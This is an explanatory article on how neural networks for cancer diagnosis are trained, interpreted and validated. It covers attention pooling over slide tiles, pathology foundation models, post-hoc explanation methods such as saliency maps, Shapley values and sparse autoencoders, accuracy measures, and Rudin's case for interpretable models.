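# Neural networks in cancer diagnosis: why they are hard to interpret, develop and validate

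## How a neural network is trained to recognise cancer

A neural network is a computer model that turns an input, such as an image, into an output using many layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers supply examples, and a training procedure uses them to set the weights, so nobody writes the rules the network follows. Researchers have built networks that detect cancer in biopsy slides, photographs of cells, blood tests and scans, and a few products are now in clinical use. However, the weights do not show why a network gives a particular output, and networks that are highly accurate on stored cases are often less accurate at new hospitals.

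Suppose a laboratory scans a prostate biopsy and the software returns a cancer probability of 0.97. The pathologist, who had thought the tissue benign, asks the developer why. The developer can print every weight in the network and every intermediate number it computed for this slide, but nothing in the printout corresponds to a finding a pathologist would report, such as crowded glands or enlarged nuclei. The score may reflect a small tumour that the pathologist missed, or a colour cast typical of the hospital that supplied most of the cancer cases in the training data, but the developer cannot tell which from the printout.

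### Training by loss

Training starts with labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the diagnosis that developers treat as correct (the reference standard). For a biopsy, this is usually a pathologist's diagnosis. Each layer of the network multiplies its input numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The results become the input to the next layer. A last step converts the final number to a value between 0 and 1, which developers read as the probability p that the sample shows cancer.

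A formula called the loss then measures how wrong p was. The usual choice for a yes-or-no diagnosis is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is the label, 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer, and log is the natural logarithm. For a true cancer, the second term is zero and the loss is −log p. The loss is about 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.30 for 0.1, so confident mistakes give the largest losses.

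The training program next works out, for every weight, how a slight increase in that weight would change the loss. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the cycle with more examples, often many thousands of times. Developers usually stop training when the loss no longer falls on a set of cases they held back for this check.

The loss measures only how far the network's prediction is from the label, so any feature that brings the two closer lowers it, whether or not that feature is a sign of disease. If most of the cancer slides came from a laboratory whose scanner gives a bluish tint, the tint lowers the loss just as malignant nuclei do, and it may be much easier to learn. A feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease is called a shortcut. It fails when the data change, for instance when slides come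 from a hospital with a different scanner. *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which performance fell substantially because the labels were correlated with traces of staining, scanning or laboratory processing, known as hospital signatures.

### What goes in

Much of what a developer has to build depends on the form of the input, and biopsy slides are the hardest to handle. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (Wang and Odabachian, 2026) describes how a laboratory fixes the tissue, embeds it, cuts a thin section and stains it, typically with hematoxylin and eosin, before a scanner photographs the section piece by piece at 20× or 40× magnification and stitches the pieces together. The resulting whole-slide image often has billions of pixels and takes up about 1 to 2 gigabytes at 20×, but it usually has only one label for the entire image.

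A photograph of a single cell, for example from a blood smear, is small enough for a network to process whole, and its label applies to that one cell. Many networks for such images are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters of weights across the picture. According to Wang and Odabachian, the early layers of these networks detect edges, colour gradients and textures, while deeper layers respond to increasingly complex cell shapes and tissue arrangements.

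One person's blood results form a row of numbers, such as protein concentrations or measurements on DNA fragments, and each column always holds the same quantity. Developers often analyse these rows with models that are not neural networks, such as logistic regression (a single weighted sum converted into a probability) and collections of decision trees. Logistic regression normally trains on the same loss as above. Any of these models can learn a shortcut. For example, if the cancer patients' tubes waited longer before analysis, a column that reflects waiting time will predict the label.

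### From tiles to a slide-level result

A slide image can contain billions of pixels, too many for a network of ordinary design to process at once, so developers cut it into tiles. Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026) describe a current pipeline in full in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*. Their main product is a search tool for archives of rare tumours. It includes a network that separates tumour from non-tumour tissue to select the region to search with. They cut each slide into squares of 512 × 512 pixels, each covering 256 × 256 micrometres of tissue, and discarded those with too little usable tissue. A second, already trained network, called an encoder, then turned each tile into a feature vector, a list of 384 to 2,048 numbers depending on the encoder.

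The last step is to turn thousands of feature vectors into one answer. Roesel and colleagues had 3,158,361 tiles for the 137 tumour cases, or about 23,000 for each "yes" label, and no label for any single tile. Machine-learning researchers call this multiple instance learning. The label belongs to a bag of instances (here, tiles), and the bag is positive if at least one instance is. The order of the tiles should not affect the answer.

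Two simple ways of pooling the tiles meet that condition. One takes the maximum over all tiles. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, point out that training on a maximum over tile labels leads to vanishing gradients, where the signal for adjusting the weights becomes too weak to be useful. The other takes the plain average, which dilutes the signal from small tumours. If 20 tiles out of 20,000 contain cancer, they make up 0.1% of the average.

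Ilse and colleagues proposed a weighted average in which training sets the weighting too. This is attention pooling, and pathology networks still use it widely. It consists of two formulas:

a_k = exp(w·tanh(V h_k)) / Σ_j exp(w·tanh(V h_j))

z = Σ_k a_k h_k

The vector h_k is the list of M numbers that describes the features of tile k. V is a table of weights with L rows and M columns, and multiplying it by h_k gives L numbers, each a different weighted sum of the tile's features. Ilse and colleagues tried L = 64, 128 and 256 and found only minor differences. The function tanh maps each of these sums to a value between −1 and 1. The vector w holds L further weights, and the product w·tanh(V h_k) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to give a single score for the tile. The exponential function exp makes every score positive and widens the gaps between them. The sum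 in the denominator runs over all tiles j in the slide, so the attention weights a_k add up to 1 however many tiles there are. The vector z is the weighted average of the feature vectors and describes the whole slide in M numbers.

If three tiles have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1. Dividing each by the total of 9.39 gives attention weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. In the case of the small tumour, if the 20 cancerous tiles each score 7 points above the other 19,980, they receive about 52% of the total weight, compared with 0.1% in a plain average.

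A final classifier multiplies z by one more list of weights and turns the sum into the probability p. Training then uses the slide's label and the loss as before, and adjusts V and w as well as the classifier's weights. Ilse and colleagues also proposed a gated variant, which many pipelines use, including that of Roesel and colleagues. It multiplies each entry of tanh(V h_k) by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the same tile with a separate table of weights, U. The gate is added because tanh is close to a straight line for inputs between −1 and 1, which limits the patterns that the scores can express.

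A tile can receive high attention without receiving a high tumour score from the classifier. The classifier can score a single tile from its h_k, and Roesel and colleagues note that this score and the attention weight can "decouple" when the network is trained only on slide labels. They therefore added two terms to the loss. One increases attention to the tiles that the classifier scores highest. The other trains the classifier directly on tiles from tumour-free patients, which are all certain to be negative. Without such terms, heatmaps drawn from attention weights may highlight tiles that the classifier does not score as tumour.

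### Pathology foundation models

The encoder that produces the feature vectors is by far the largest part of such a system. Training it on labelled cancer slides alone would take more expert labelling than most hospitals can afford. Developers now mostly use a pathology foundation model, a large encoder pre-trained on many unlabelled slides, and reuse its feature vectors for specific tasks. They then need only a small labelled set to train the pooling and the classifier, often keeping the encoder's weights frozen.

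Pre-training without labels still needs a loss, which is calculated from the images themselves. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes two main approaches. In one, the program hides parts of an image and trains the network to predict them. In the other, it makes two altered versions of the same image and trains the network to produce matching descriptions of them. *DaX* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that draws on both. A "student" network receives small crops of tissue, with nuclei and pieces of gland, and learns to match the output of a slowly changing "teacher" copy, which receives larger crops of the same region. The program also rotates the crops, shifts their colours and blurs them, so that descriptions that depend on stain or focus match poorly and raise the loss. This is meant to discourage the network from using shortcuts, but it covers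 only the kinds of variation that the developers thought to simulate.

These models have grown quickly. *Atlas* (2025) lists UNI, an earlier model that many researchers still use for comparison, at 300 million weights and 100,000 slides. *PLUTO-4* (Padigela, Nofallah and colleagues, November 2025) reports pre-training on 551,164 slides from 137,144 patients, cut into about 640 million tiles. In January 2026, Alber and colleagues introduced Atlas 2, which has 2 billion weights and was trained on 5.5 million slides. They call it the largest tile-based model to date. Other models describe whole slides. PRISM2, presented in *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue* (Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues, July 2026), pools the output of a tile encoder and passes it to a language model of 4 billion weights. It was trained on 2.3 million slides and their 685,000 clinical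 reports.

It is less clear whether the amount of training data is what matters. Zhao and colleagues pre-trained DaX on only 104,569 public slides, and it had the highest average score among the models they compared on 161 tasks. They built the benchmark themselves, and all its data are retrospective. Models trained on more slides generally did better on it, but models of similar size differed notably. Zhao and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark that found no strong correlation between performance and the number of slides.

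### Why the weights are not reasons

In the prostate biopsy example, the pooling step computes z as a weighted sum, so the developer can calculate how much each tile added to the final score, and might find that one tile near the edge of the tissue contributed more than any other. The pathologist would then know where to look, but not what about the tile mattered, because the tile enters the calculation as a list of, say, 2,048 unlabelled numbers.

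Collecting the tiles for which an entry is large does not always show what the entry represents. If entry 311 were large only for tiles with dividing cells, it could be given that label. Networks do contain some units (single positions in a layer) like this, but many others respond to a mixture of unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction across several units. For example, two units can store three features. If the units are drawn as the axes of a graph, the features are three arrows from the origin, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present, the values of the two units together identify it, but at least two of the arrows have a component along each axis, so neither unit represents a single feature. This works because few features are present in any one input, so they seldom interfere.

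In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), as features became rarer in the training data, small artificial networks represented more features than they had units, and a growing number of units responded to several features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes most units in modern transformers, the type of network behind nearly all pathology foundation models, as responding to several features, and some as responding to only one, perhaps for the most important or frequent features. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) starts from the same account in work on chest X-rays. This evidence comes from outside pathology, so researchers would have to measure how thoroughly a given slide encoder mixes its features. Reading the weights one at a time is a poor way to find the reasons for a network's output, because each feature is spread over many units that also help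 represent other features, and a model like Atlas 2 has 2 billion weights connecting its units.

### Measuring accuracy

A network can be accurate even if nobody can interpret it, and researchers measure accuracy in several ways that are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without cancer who test negative. Both depend on a threshold, because the network outputs a probability and someone has to choose how high it must be to count as positive. Lowering the threshold detects more cancers but also produces more false positives.

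The AUC, or area under the curve, measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random cancer case above a random non-cancer case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Vorontsov and colleagues report an AUC of 0.967 for PRISM2 on detecting invasive cancer across 16 tissues of origin, meaning that the cancer case scores higher in about 97 of 100 such pairs. They also compared PRISM2 with three specialised commercial products from Paige, a company where several of them work. They first compared balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, using a threshold of 0.5 for PRISM2 and carefully tuned thresholds for the products. Because the thresholds alone could cause a difference in balanced accuracy, they also compared AUCs. PRISM2 matched or outperformed the products on both measures. To use such a model, however, a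 hospital still has to fix a threshold, and one that suits its scanner may be wrong for another hospital's.

A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely she is to have cancer. This is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are truly cancer, and it depends on how common cancer is among the people tested. For example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 92% in a clinic for suspicious findings, where 40% of people have cancer, but only about 10% in a screening programme, where 0.6% do.

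| | Clinic (40% have cancer) | Screening (0.6% have cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 4,000 | 60 |
| Correctly flagged | 3,600 | 54 |
| People without cancer | 6,000 | 9,940 |
| Wrongly flagged | 300 | 497 |
| Positive predictive value | 3,600 / 3,900 ≈ 92% | 54 / 551 ≈ 10% |

Both columns describe the same network with the same threshold, sensitivity and specificity, but a positive result is nearly always right in the clinic and wrong nine times out of ten in the screening programme. A developer who tests the network on a stored collection in which half the slides show cancer will therefore see a far higher positive predictive value than a screening service would.

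All these figures also depend on which cases the developer tests. If information from the test cases reaches the training process, which is called data leakage, the measured accuracy is too high. This happens most often when some of a patient's slides are in the training set and others are in the test set. The slides share tissue and often a staining batch, so a network can do well on the test slides by matching them to the training slides. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by keeping all slides from one patient in the same set and by excluding their benchmark datasets from pre-training.

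Putting different patients in the training and test sets does not expose shortcuts if all the slides come from one hospital, because the scanner's tint is the same in both sets. To expose them, developers need external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from institutions that supplied no training data. One test by Vorontsov and colleagues comes close to this. For staging breast cancer from lymph nodes, they trained the final classifier on slides from some institutions and tested it on slides from another.

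Researchers disagree about what should justify relying on an output like the 0.97 for the prostate biopsy. Some think a separate method, applied after training, can explain the output well enough for a doctor to judge it. Others think a diagnostic model should be interpretable by design, so that a person can inspect the parts of its calculation. A third group thinks the justification should be the model's tested performance on the patients it is meant for, whether or not anyone can explain a single result.

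## The view that a black-box diagnosis can be explained afterwards

Supporters of post-hoc explanation think a neural network can stay opaque as long as a separate method, applied after training, supplies reasons that a pathologist can check. A pathologist has to answer for the cancer reports she signs. In the prostate biopsy example, she must either change her benign diagnosis or stand by it, and a score of 0.97 gives her nothing to check. If she knew that the score came from a cluster of small, crowded glands at the edge of the tissue, she could look at them again, order another stain and reach a conclusion she could defend to a surgeon or a patient.

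The argument has some legal backing. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, point out that European guidance and the EU's AI Act emphasise transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. They study Gleason grading, which assigns prostate cancer a pattern from 3 to 5 according to the architecture of its glands. They consider the tissue evidence behind a grade as important as the grade itself, because experts often disagree about borderline patterns. A pathologist who receives only "pattern 4" cannot tell whether the software found glands that she missed or classified the same glands differently.

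Explanations may also expose faults before they harm patients. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists diagnostic networks that used the type of scanner, text markers on X-rays, chest drains or surgical ink on the skin instead of signs of disease. A heatmap centred on a chest drain would reveal the fault before anyone tested the network at another hospital.

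A third argument is that networks may have learned something pathologists do not know. In *Learning from deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict survival in colorectal cancer, with survival time as its only label. They used a second network to group small patches of tissue by visual similarity and examined the groups most strongly associated with the predictions. One group showed high-grade tumour close to fat. This "tumour-adipose feature" predicted poor survival by itself, and both pathologists and researchers without pathology training could recognise it after seeing examples. Its biological significance was still unclear.

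Several groups in pathology AI now hold some version of this view. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), from Jakob Nikolas Kather's group in Dresden, states that trust "depends on alignment between internal representations and established pathological reasoning". *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, June 2026) describes opacity as a major obstacle to clinical use and offers developers a method to find and correct failures. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, 2026) calls for explanations "in terms a human can interpret and verify", mainly to produce hypotheses for pathologists to test.

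### Heatmaps

Most post-hoc methods for images score pixels or regions by importance. Gradient saliency uses the same calculus as training, but the program leaves the weights alone and works out how a slight change in each pixel x_i would alter the cancer score S:

saliency of pixel i = |∂S/∂x_i|

The map shows where the score is most sensitive to tiny changes in this image, but not how much each region contributes to the score. If a slide contains a large tumour and the score is already close to its maximum, small changes to the tumour barely change the score. The map may then be dark over the tumour, even though removing the tumour would change the diagnosis.

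Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks, works on a late layer instead of the pixels. Each filter in that layer produces a coarse grid of values, A^k, showing where its pattern occurs in the image. The program averages the gradient of S over the grid to get a single weight α_k for the filter, then adds up the weighted grids:

map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only regions that raise the score remain. The program then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image. For a tile 224 pixels wide, the grid is often 7 × 7, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Grad-CAM therefore shows only the approximate location of the regions that raise the score.

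For whole slides, developers usually colour each tile by its attention-pooling weight, a_k. The map shows which tiles had high weights, but not what in a tile mattered or whether it raised the cancer score. Lazard and colleagues point out that an expert must then inspect the highlighted tiles and decide what they have in common, which is slow and subjective.

Heatmaps are also less useful for detecting shortcuts that, unlike a chest drain, are not visible objects with a location. If a network relies on the colour cast of one hospital's stain, the heatmap may highlight tumour glands that carry the cast, and a pathologist would see nothing wrong. Achara and colleagues describe a related problem in brain scans, from which networks can identify a patient's sex although clinicians generally cannot find the features that reveal it. To detect shortcuts, they rank image regions by importance over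 a whole dataset and compare the ranking with that of a second network, trained to predict the suspected shortcut. They tested this method on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, but not on pathology slides.

### Dividing a score among blood results

The measurements in a blood test already have names that doctors know, so the main problem is how to divide the model's score among them. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by adding the measurements to the model's input one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the score. The method works for any model, including decision trees and logistic regression.

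Suppose a model gives a baseline cancer risk of 2%. The risk is 6% with low haemoglobin alone, 4% with raised platelets alone, and 12% with both.

| Order | Added by haemoglobin | Added by platelets |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin first | 6 − 2 = 4 points | 12 − 6 = 6 points |
| Platelets first | 12 − 4 = 8 points | 4 − 2 = 2 points |
| Average | 6 points | 4 points |

Haemoglobin receives 6 points and platelets 4, which sum to the rise of 10 points from 2% to 12%. For n results, the general formula is:

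φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φ_i is the credit for result i, S runs over every set of the other results, |S| is the number of results in S, and v(S) is the model's output given only the results in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the results in S come before i. With 20 results there are more than a million sets, so programs usually approximate the sum or use the structure of a particular model.

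The two numbers don't show how the results combine. Haemoglobin alone adds 4 points and platelets alone add 2, so the other 4 of the 10 points appear only when both are abnormal. The Shapley calculation splits those 4 points equally, and a doctor who sees only "6 and 4" cannot tell that they came from the combination. The credits also depend on the choice of reference group. Most models need a value in every column, so to score haemoglobin alone, the program fills in the platelet count from a reference group, and a different group can give different credits.

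The credits also do not identify the cause of the disease. Low haemoglobin can result from a bleeding bowel tumour but does not cause the tumour. A transfusion would raise the patient's haemoglobin and lower the model's risk estimate without removing the cancer. If the model had learned a shortcut, such as using the tubes' waiting time, the shortcut would also receive credit, and that credit would correctly describe the model.

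### Concepts and written rationales

A slide has no named features, as a table does, but a researcher can name a concept and test whether the network is sensitive to it. In Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), she chooses a concept, such as cribriform glands, whose many small openings make them look like a sieve. She collects tiles that show it and tiles that do not, and passes both sets through the network. A linear classifier then finds the direction in one layer's activations that best separates the two sets. For each of a set of cancer images, the program calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the cancer score. If the score rises for 90% of the images, and random directions give about 50%, the network is sensitive to something associated with cribriform glands.

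TCAV tests only the concepts that someone chooses, so it cannot reveal an unsuspected shortcut. The direction also captures whatever else distinguishes the two sets of tiles. If most of the cribriform examples came from one laboratory, the direction may partly represent that laboratory's stain.

Vision-language models, trained on images paired with text, can write a rationale in a pathologist's vocabulary. The simplest way to get one is to give the model the slide and ask why it shows cancer. The answer is easy to read, but the model composes it from words that are likely to accompany such an image, and "crowded glands" and "enlarged nuclei" are likely for almost any prostate cancer. If a separate classifier produced the 0.97, nothing in this procedure connects the text to that classifier's calculation.

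Lazard and colleagues devised a closer connection, which they call SCOPE. Their vision-language model places tiles and phrases in the same space of vectors, and they assembled a bank of 989 terms for tissue features from the captions of educational pathology videos. SCOPE rewrites the pooled slide vector z as a weighted sum of a few term vectors d_i, plus a remainder r:

z = s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + … + r

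The final classifier multiplies z by a list of weights c, so each term s_i d_i adds exactly s_i (c·d_i) to the score before it is converted to a probability. The program combines these contributions over many slides, and a large language model turns them into a short description of what separates one class of tumour from another.

Lazard and colleagues tested the descriptions against reference texts curated by pathologists for 11 tumour classes. They used an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of stated features that are correct with the share of expected features that appear. Another language model did the scoring, and its scores correlated at 0.87 with an expert's. SCOPE averaged 0.50, while an older approach reached only 0.11, not significantly better than the 0.09 for randomly chosen terms. The older approach scores each term separately by its similarity to each tile,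 whereas SCOPE makes the many related terms that are similar to a tile compete with each other.

An F1 of 0.50 means that many features are wrong or missing, and the test favours textbook answers. If a classifier had learned a scanner's tint, the correct explanation would be the tint, which no reference text mentions. The bank contains only terms for tissue features, so the tint's contribution would be assigned to the remainder or to a term that happens to resemble it.

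### Images that a network scores highly

A researcher can use class visualisation to study what a network has learned about a whole class, such as tumour tissue, rather than to explain one patient's result. The program starts from a random image and, keeping the network's weights fixed, adjusts the image step by step to raise the score for that class. Gustav and colleagues repeated this adjustment 8,192 times per image.

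An activation atlas also covers the transitions between classes. To build one, Gustav and colleagues recorded the numbers that real tiles produced at layer 14 of 24 in the foundation model UNI. They arranged the tiles on a flat map so that tiles with similar numbers lay close together, divided the map into a grid and averaged the numbers in each cell. For each cell, the program then adjusted a random image until it produced numbers close to that average.

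Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, independently labelled the artificial images and real tiles. The first task had nine types of colorectal tissue. Gustav and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.75 for real tiles and 0.31 for class visualisations. Fat, lymphocytes, normal mucosa and tumour remained fairly recognisable, but the pathologists often confused connective tissue with smooth muscle.

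For the atlases, agreement was 0.58 on colorectal tissue, 0.82 for a few very different cancers (such as sarcoma and melanoma), and 0.11 for eleven finer categories that treated colon and rectal adenocarcinoma as separate classes. Gustav and colleagues think the low figure reflects real similarity between the diseases, since experts also agreed less about real tiles from those cancers. That is plausible for colon and rectum, but it does not explain the fall from 0.75 to 0.31 in the colorectal task, where the classifier was 92% accurate and pathologists largely agreed on the real tissue. Much of what distinguishes the classes must have been lost in making the images.

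Gustav and colleagues measured whether pathologists agreed about the images, but did not test whether the images were correct explanations. They describe both methods as exploratory summaries of what a network has learned. The pathologist with the prostate biopsy could not use either method to find out why her slide scored 0.97.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition, the mixing of many features across the same units. It is a small second network that converts a tile's feature vector h into a much longer list f, in which only a few entries are non-zero, and then rebuilds h from that list. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use this form:

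f = ReLU(E(h − d) + e)

ĥ = D f + d

loss = ‖ĥ − h‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

E and D are tables of weights, and e and d are lists of constants. Training sets all of them. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector ĥ. The second penalises large or numerous entries in f, and λ sets the balance between the two. Here h has 768 numbers and f has 3,840. Researchers hope that each entry of f will respond to one recognisable thing, such as lymphocytes or a fold in the tissue. Pathologists name an entry after looking at the tiles that activate it most strongly.

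Le and colleagues (2024) were early to apply the method to slides, in *Learning Biologically Relevant Features in a Pathology Foundation Model Using Sparse Autoencoders*. In *Histoscope* (2026), two pathologists who didn't know how the software had rated such features judged that 82% of the sets of example tiles showed a single concept. This supports the names given to the features, but a feature can be present in the vector without affecting the diagnosis. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

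### Changing a feature and watching the output

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for a model's score to change. Kim and colleagues combined this idea with a sparse autoencoder, which they trained on more than 120 million tiles from 32 types of cancer. The autoencoder turns each tile's vector of 1,280 numbers into 40,960 features and keeps the 30 largest, which preserve just over 80% of the variation in the original vectors. The researchers can then raise or lower one feature, rebuild the vector and pass it to a classifier. An image generator also draws a tile from the altered vector, so that a pathologist can see, for example, the tissue fill with lymphocytes. However, the generator is a separate network, so some details in the picture may come from its own training instead of the altered feature.

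They first examined a network that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. They ranked its features using integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, which reduces the problem of scores that are already near their maximum. Switching off the top five features changed the result from tumour to normal in over 80% of 1,000 tiles. The highest-ranked feature represented sheets and cords of large tumour cells with enlarged nuclei, which is what a pathologist would look for.

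A second network predicted mutations in EGFR, a gene that helps determine treatment in lung cancer. Its two leading features showed "hobnail" cells, which bulge into the space inside a gland. Among 530 patients, the features had correlations of 0.19 and 0.33 with the mutation, so the stronger one accounts for only about 11% of the variation. Kim and colleagues call the link between hobnail cells and EGFR mutations previously unrecognised, but Ninomiya and colleagues had reported it in 2009. The result is therefore better evidence that the method can recover real morphology than that it finds what pathologists have missed. Kim and colleagues say the result still needs validation in independent patients.

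Their test for shortcuts was more direct. They trained a tumour classifier on tiles in which folds nearly always appeared in normal tissue, then tested it on tiles in which folds appeared with tumour. Sensitivity fell from 0.99 on data with the original bias to 0.61 on data with the reversed bias. Setting the features for folds to zero raised it to 0.95 without retraining. However, they had planted the shortcut themselves, knew what to look for and could see it in the images.

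Real differences in preparation and scanning have proved much harder to remove. Witte and colleagues scanned the same prostate tissue with two set-ups and trained a classifier to identify the set-up from an image's sparse features. They then switched off the features that identified the second set-up and predicted whether the cancer would return within five years. On those two set-ups, the AUC rose from 0.684 to 0.696, and most of the gain came from using sparse features rather than from switching any off. On four other ways of preparing or scanning the tissue, the AUC rose from 0.614 to 0.622, but only after they had switched off 3,500 of the 3,840 features, and it fell for thin sections.

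Zafeiriou and colleagues make the more basic objection that saliency maps and concept tests describe a trained model from the outside, so a highlighted region may not have contributed to the decision. In their system, the grading network takes the output of a sparse autoencoder as its input. They used outlines drawn by three pathologists on each of 812 tissue samples to name 69 of the autoencoder's 2,048 features after six gland and tumour patterns. The grading network is still opaque, but they can delete a named feature from its input and count how many grades change.

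On 506 test slides, deleting the features named for pattern 3 removed 98% of the network's pattern 3 calls, and deleting those for pattern 5 removed 90%. In a control on 100 of the slides, deleting random sets of unnamed features, matched for number and activity, never came close to the same effect, so the losses did not simply result from disturbing the input. For pattern 4, deleting the named features removed only 49% of the calls. The network could still make the other half using unnamed features, so a pathologist checking a pattern 4 grade against the named features would see only part of the evidence for it.

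## The view that diagnostic models should be interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks gaps like the one in the pattern 4 grades are unavoidable when a second method explains an opaque model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that developers should instead build models that people can interpret directly.

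Rudin mostly uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that approximates the original. If the second model matched the original on every input, it would be the original in readable form, and the opaque model would be unnecessary. An explanation simpler than the original must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it matches the original 90% of the time, it is wrong for one patient in ten, and a doctor cannot tell whether a particular patient is among them.

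Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her data, so an explanation could reproduce most of the predictions from race, even though the model never uses it. Other explanations leave out too much. She shows saliency maps for a photograph of a dog in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

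The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to those that imitate the model, which many post-hoc methods do not do. Kim and colleagues switched off five features in a network, and most of its tumour results changed to normal. This showed that those results depended on the five features, without reproducing the network. Rudin can still object that such findings are incomplete, but this objection is weaker because a doctor may need only part of the reasoning to check a result.

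Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, and she denies that these must be less accurate. She proposes a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

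### The asthma rule

A well-known case for interpretable models concerns pneumonia, not cancer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method, which learned explicit rules, produced the surprising rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

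The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and treatment there brought their death rate below the average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Without that care they are at much higher risk, so a hospital that used the rule to decide admissions might have sent home the patients who most needed treatment.

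The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk. They knew ways to correct this, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the same association, but as a single visible weight that they could change.

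Accuracy tests might never have exposed this fault, because asthma patients at another hospital would probably also have received intensive care and survived, as the rule predicted. But doctors noticed the fault only because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If a readable cancer model gave weight to an unfamiliar blood protein, doctors would have no such knowledge to check it against.

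### Additive models for blood results and other tables

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with an additive model. It replaces logistic regression's single weight for each measurement with a curve, and the version they used also includes terms for selected pairs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_ij f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here p is the probability of death, β is a baseline, f_j is the curve for measurement x_j, and f_ij is a table of values for a pair of measurements. A person can plot every term, and the plots together are the whole model. For example, a baseline risk of 10% corresponds to −2.2 on the scale of the equation's left-hand side. An age of 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If all other terms are zero, the total is −0.85, or a risk of about 30%.

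The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the earlier project had not recognised these two as problems. A doctor can set such a term to zero or redraw it. The jumps in the age curve at 67 and 86 were harder to judge, and Caruana and colleagues could only speculate about whether they came from retirement, changes in treatment or chance.

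Additive models suit blood tests because each input is already a named measurement. If low haemoglobin and raised platelets had a combined effect, a term for the pair would show it separately, whereas Shapley values divide it between the two. But a model can have too many terms to read. The pneumonia model had 56, while a second model, which predicted readmission to hospital, had more than 4,000, and the researchers examined only the terms that mattered most for individual patients.

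### Concept bottlenecks

The pixels of an image have no such names, so developers have to build named quantities into the network. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided the network into two parts. The first, g, predicts named findings from the image x, and the second, f, predicts the outcome from those findings alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

In their example, the findings include bone spurs and the outcome is the severity of arthritis. For the prostate biopsy, g might predict crowded glands and enlarged nuclei. A pathologist who disagreed about the nuclei could change that value and see how the cancer probability changed.

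Developers can train both parts together by minimising the error in the diagnosis plus λ times the error in the findings, where λ sets the balance. The diagnosis then influences how g scores the findings, and the scores can carry information beyond the findings they are named after, which researchers call information leakage. Suppose g gives "crowded glands" a score of 0.81 for slides from one laboratory and 0.84 for slides from another with more cancer cases. A pathologist would read both as "crowded glands present", but f could use the difference as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

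*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares two remedies. Developers can train g on the findings and then train f on g's predictions, which reduces leakage. They can also train f on the findings that experts recorded, which keeps each score closest to the finding it is named after. With this second method, f tends to perform worse because in use it receives g's imperfect predictions instead of the experts' labels.

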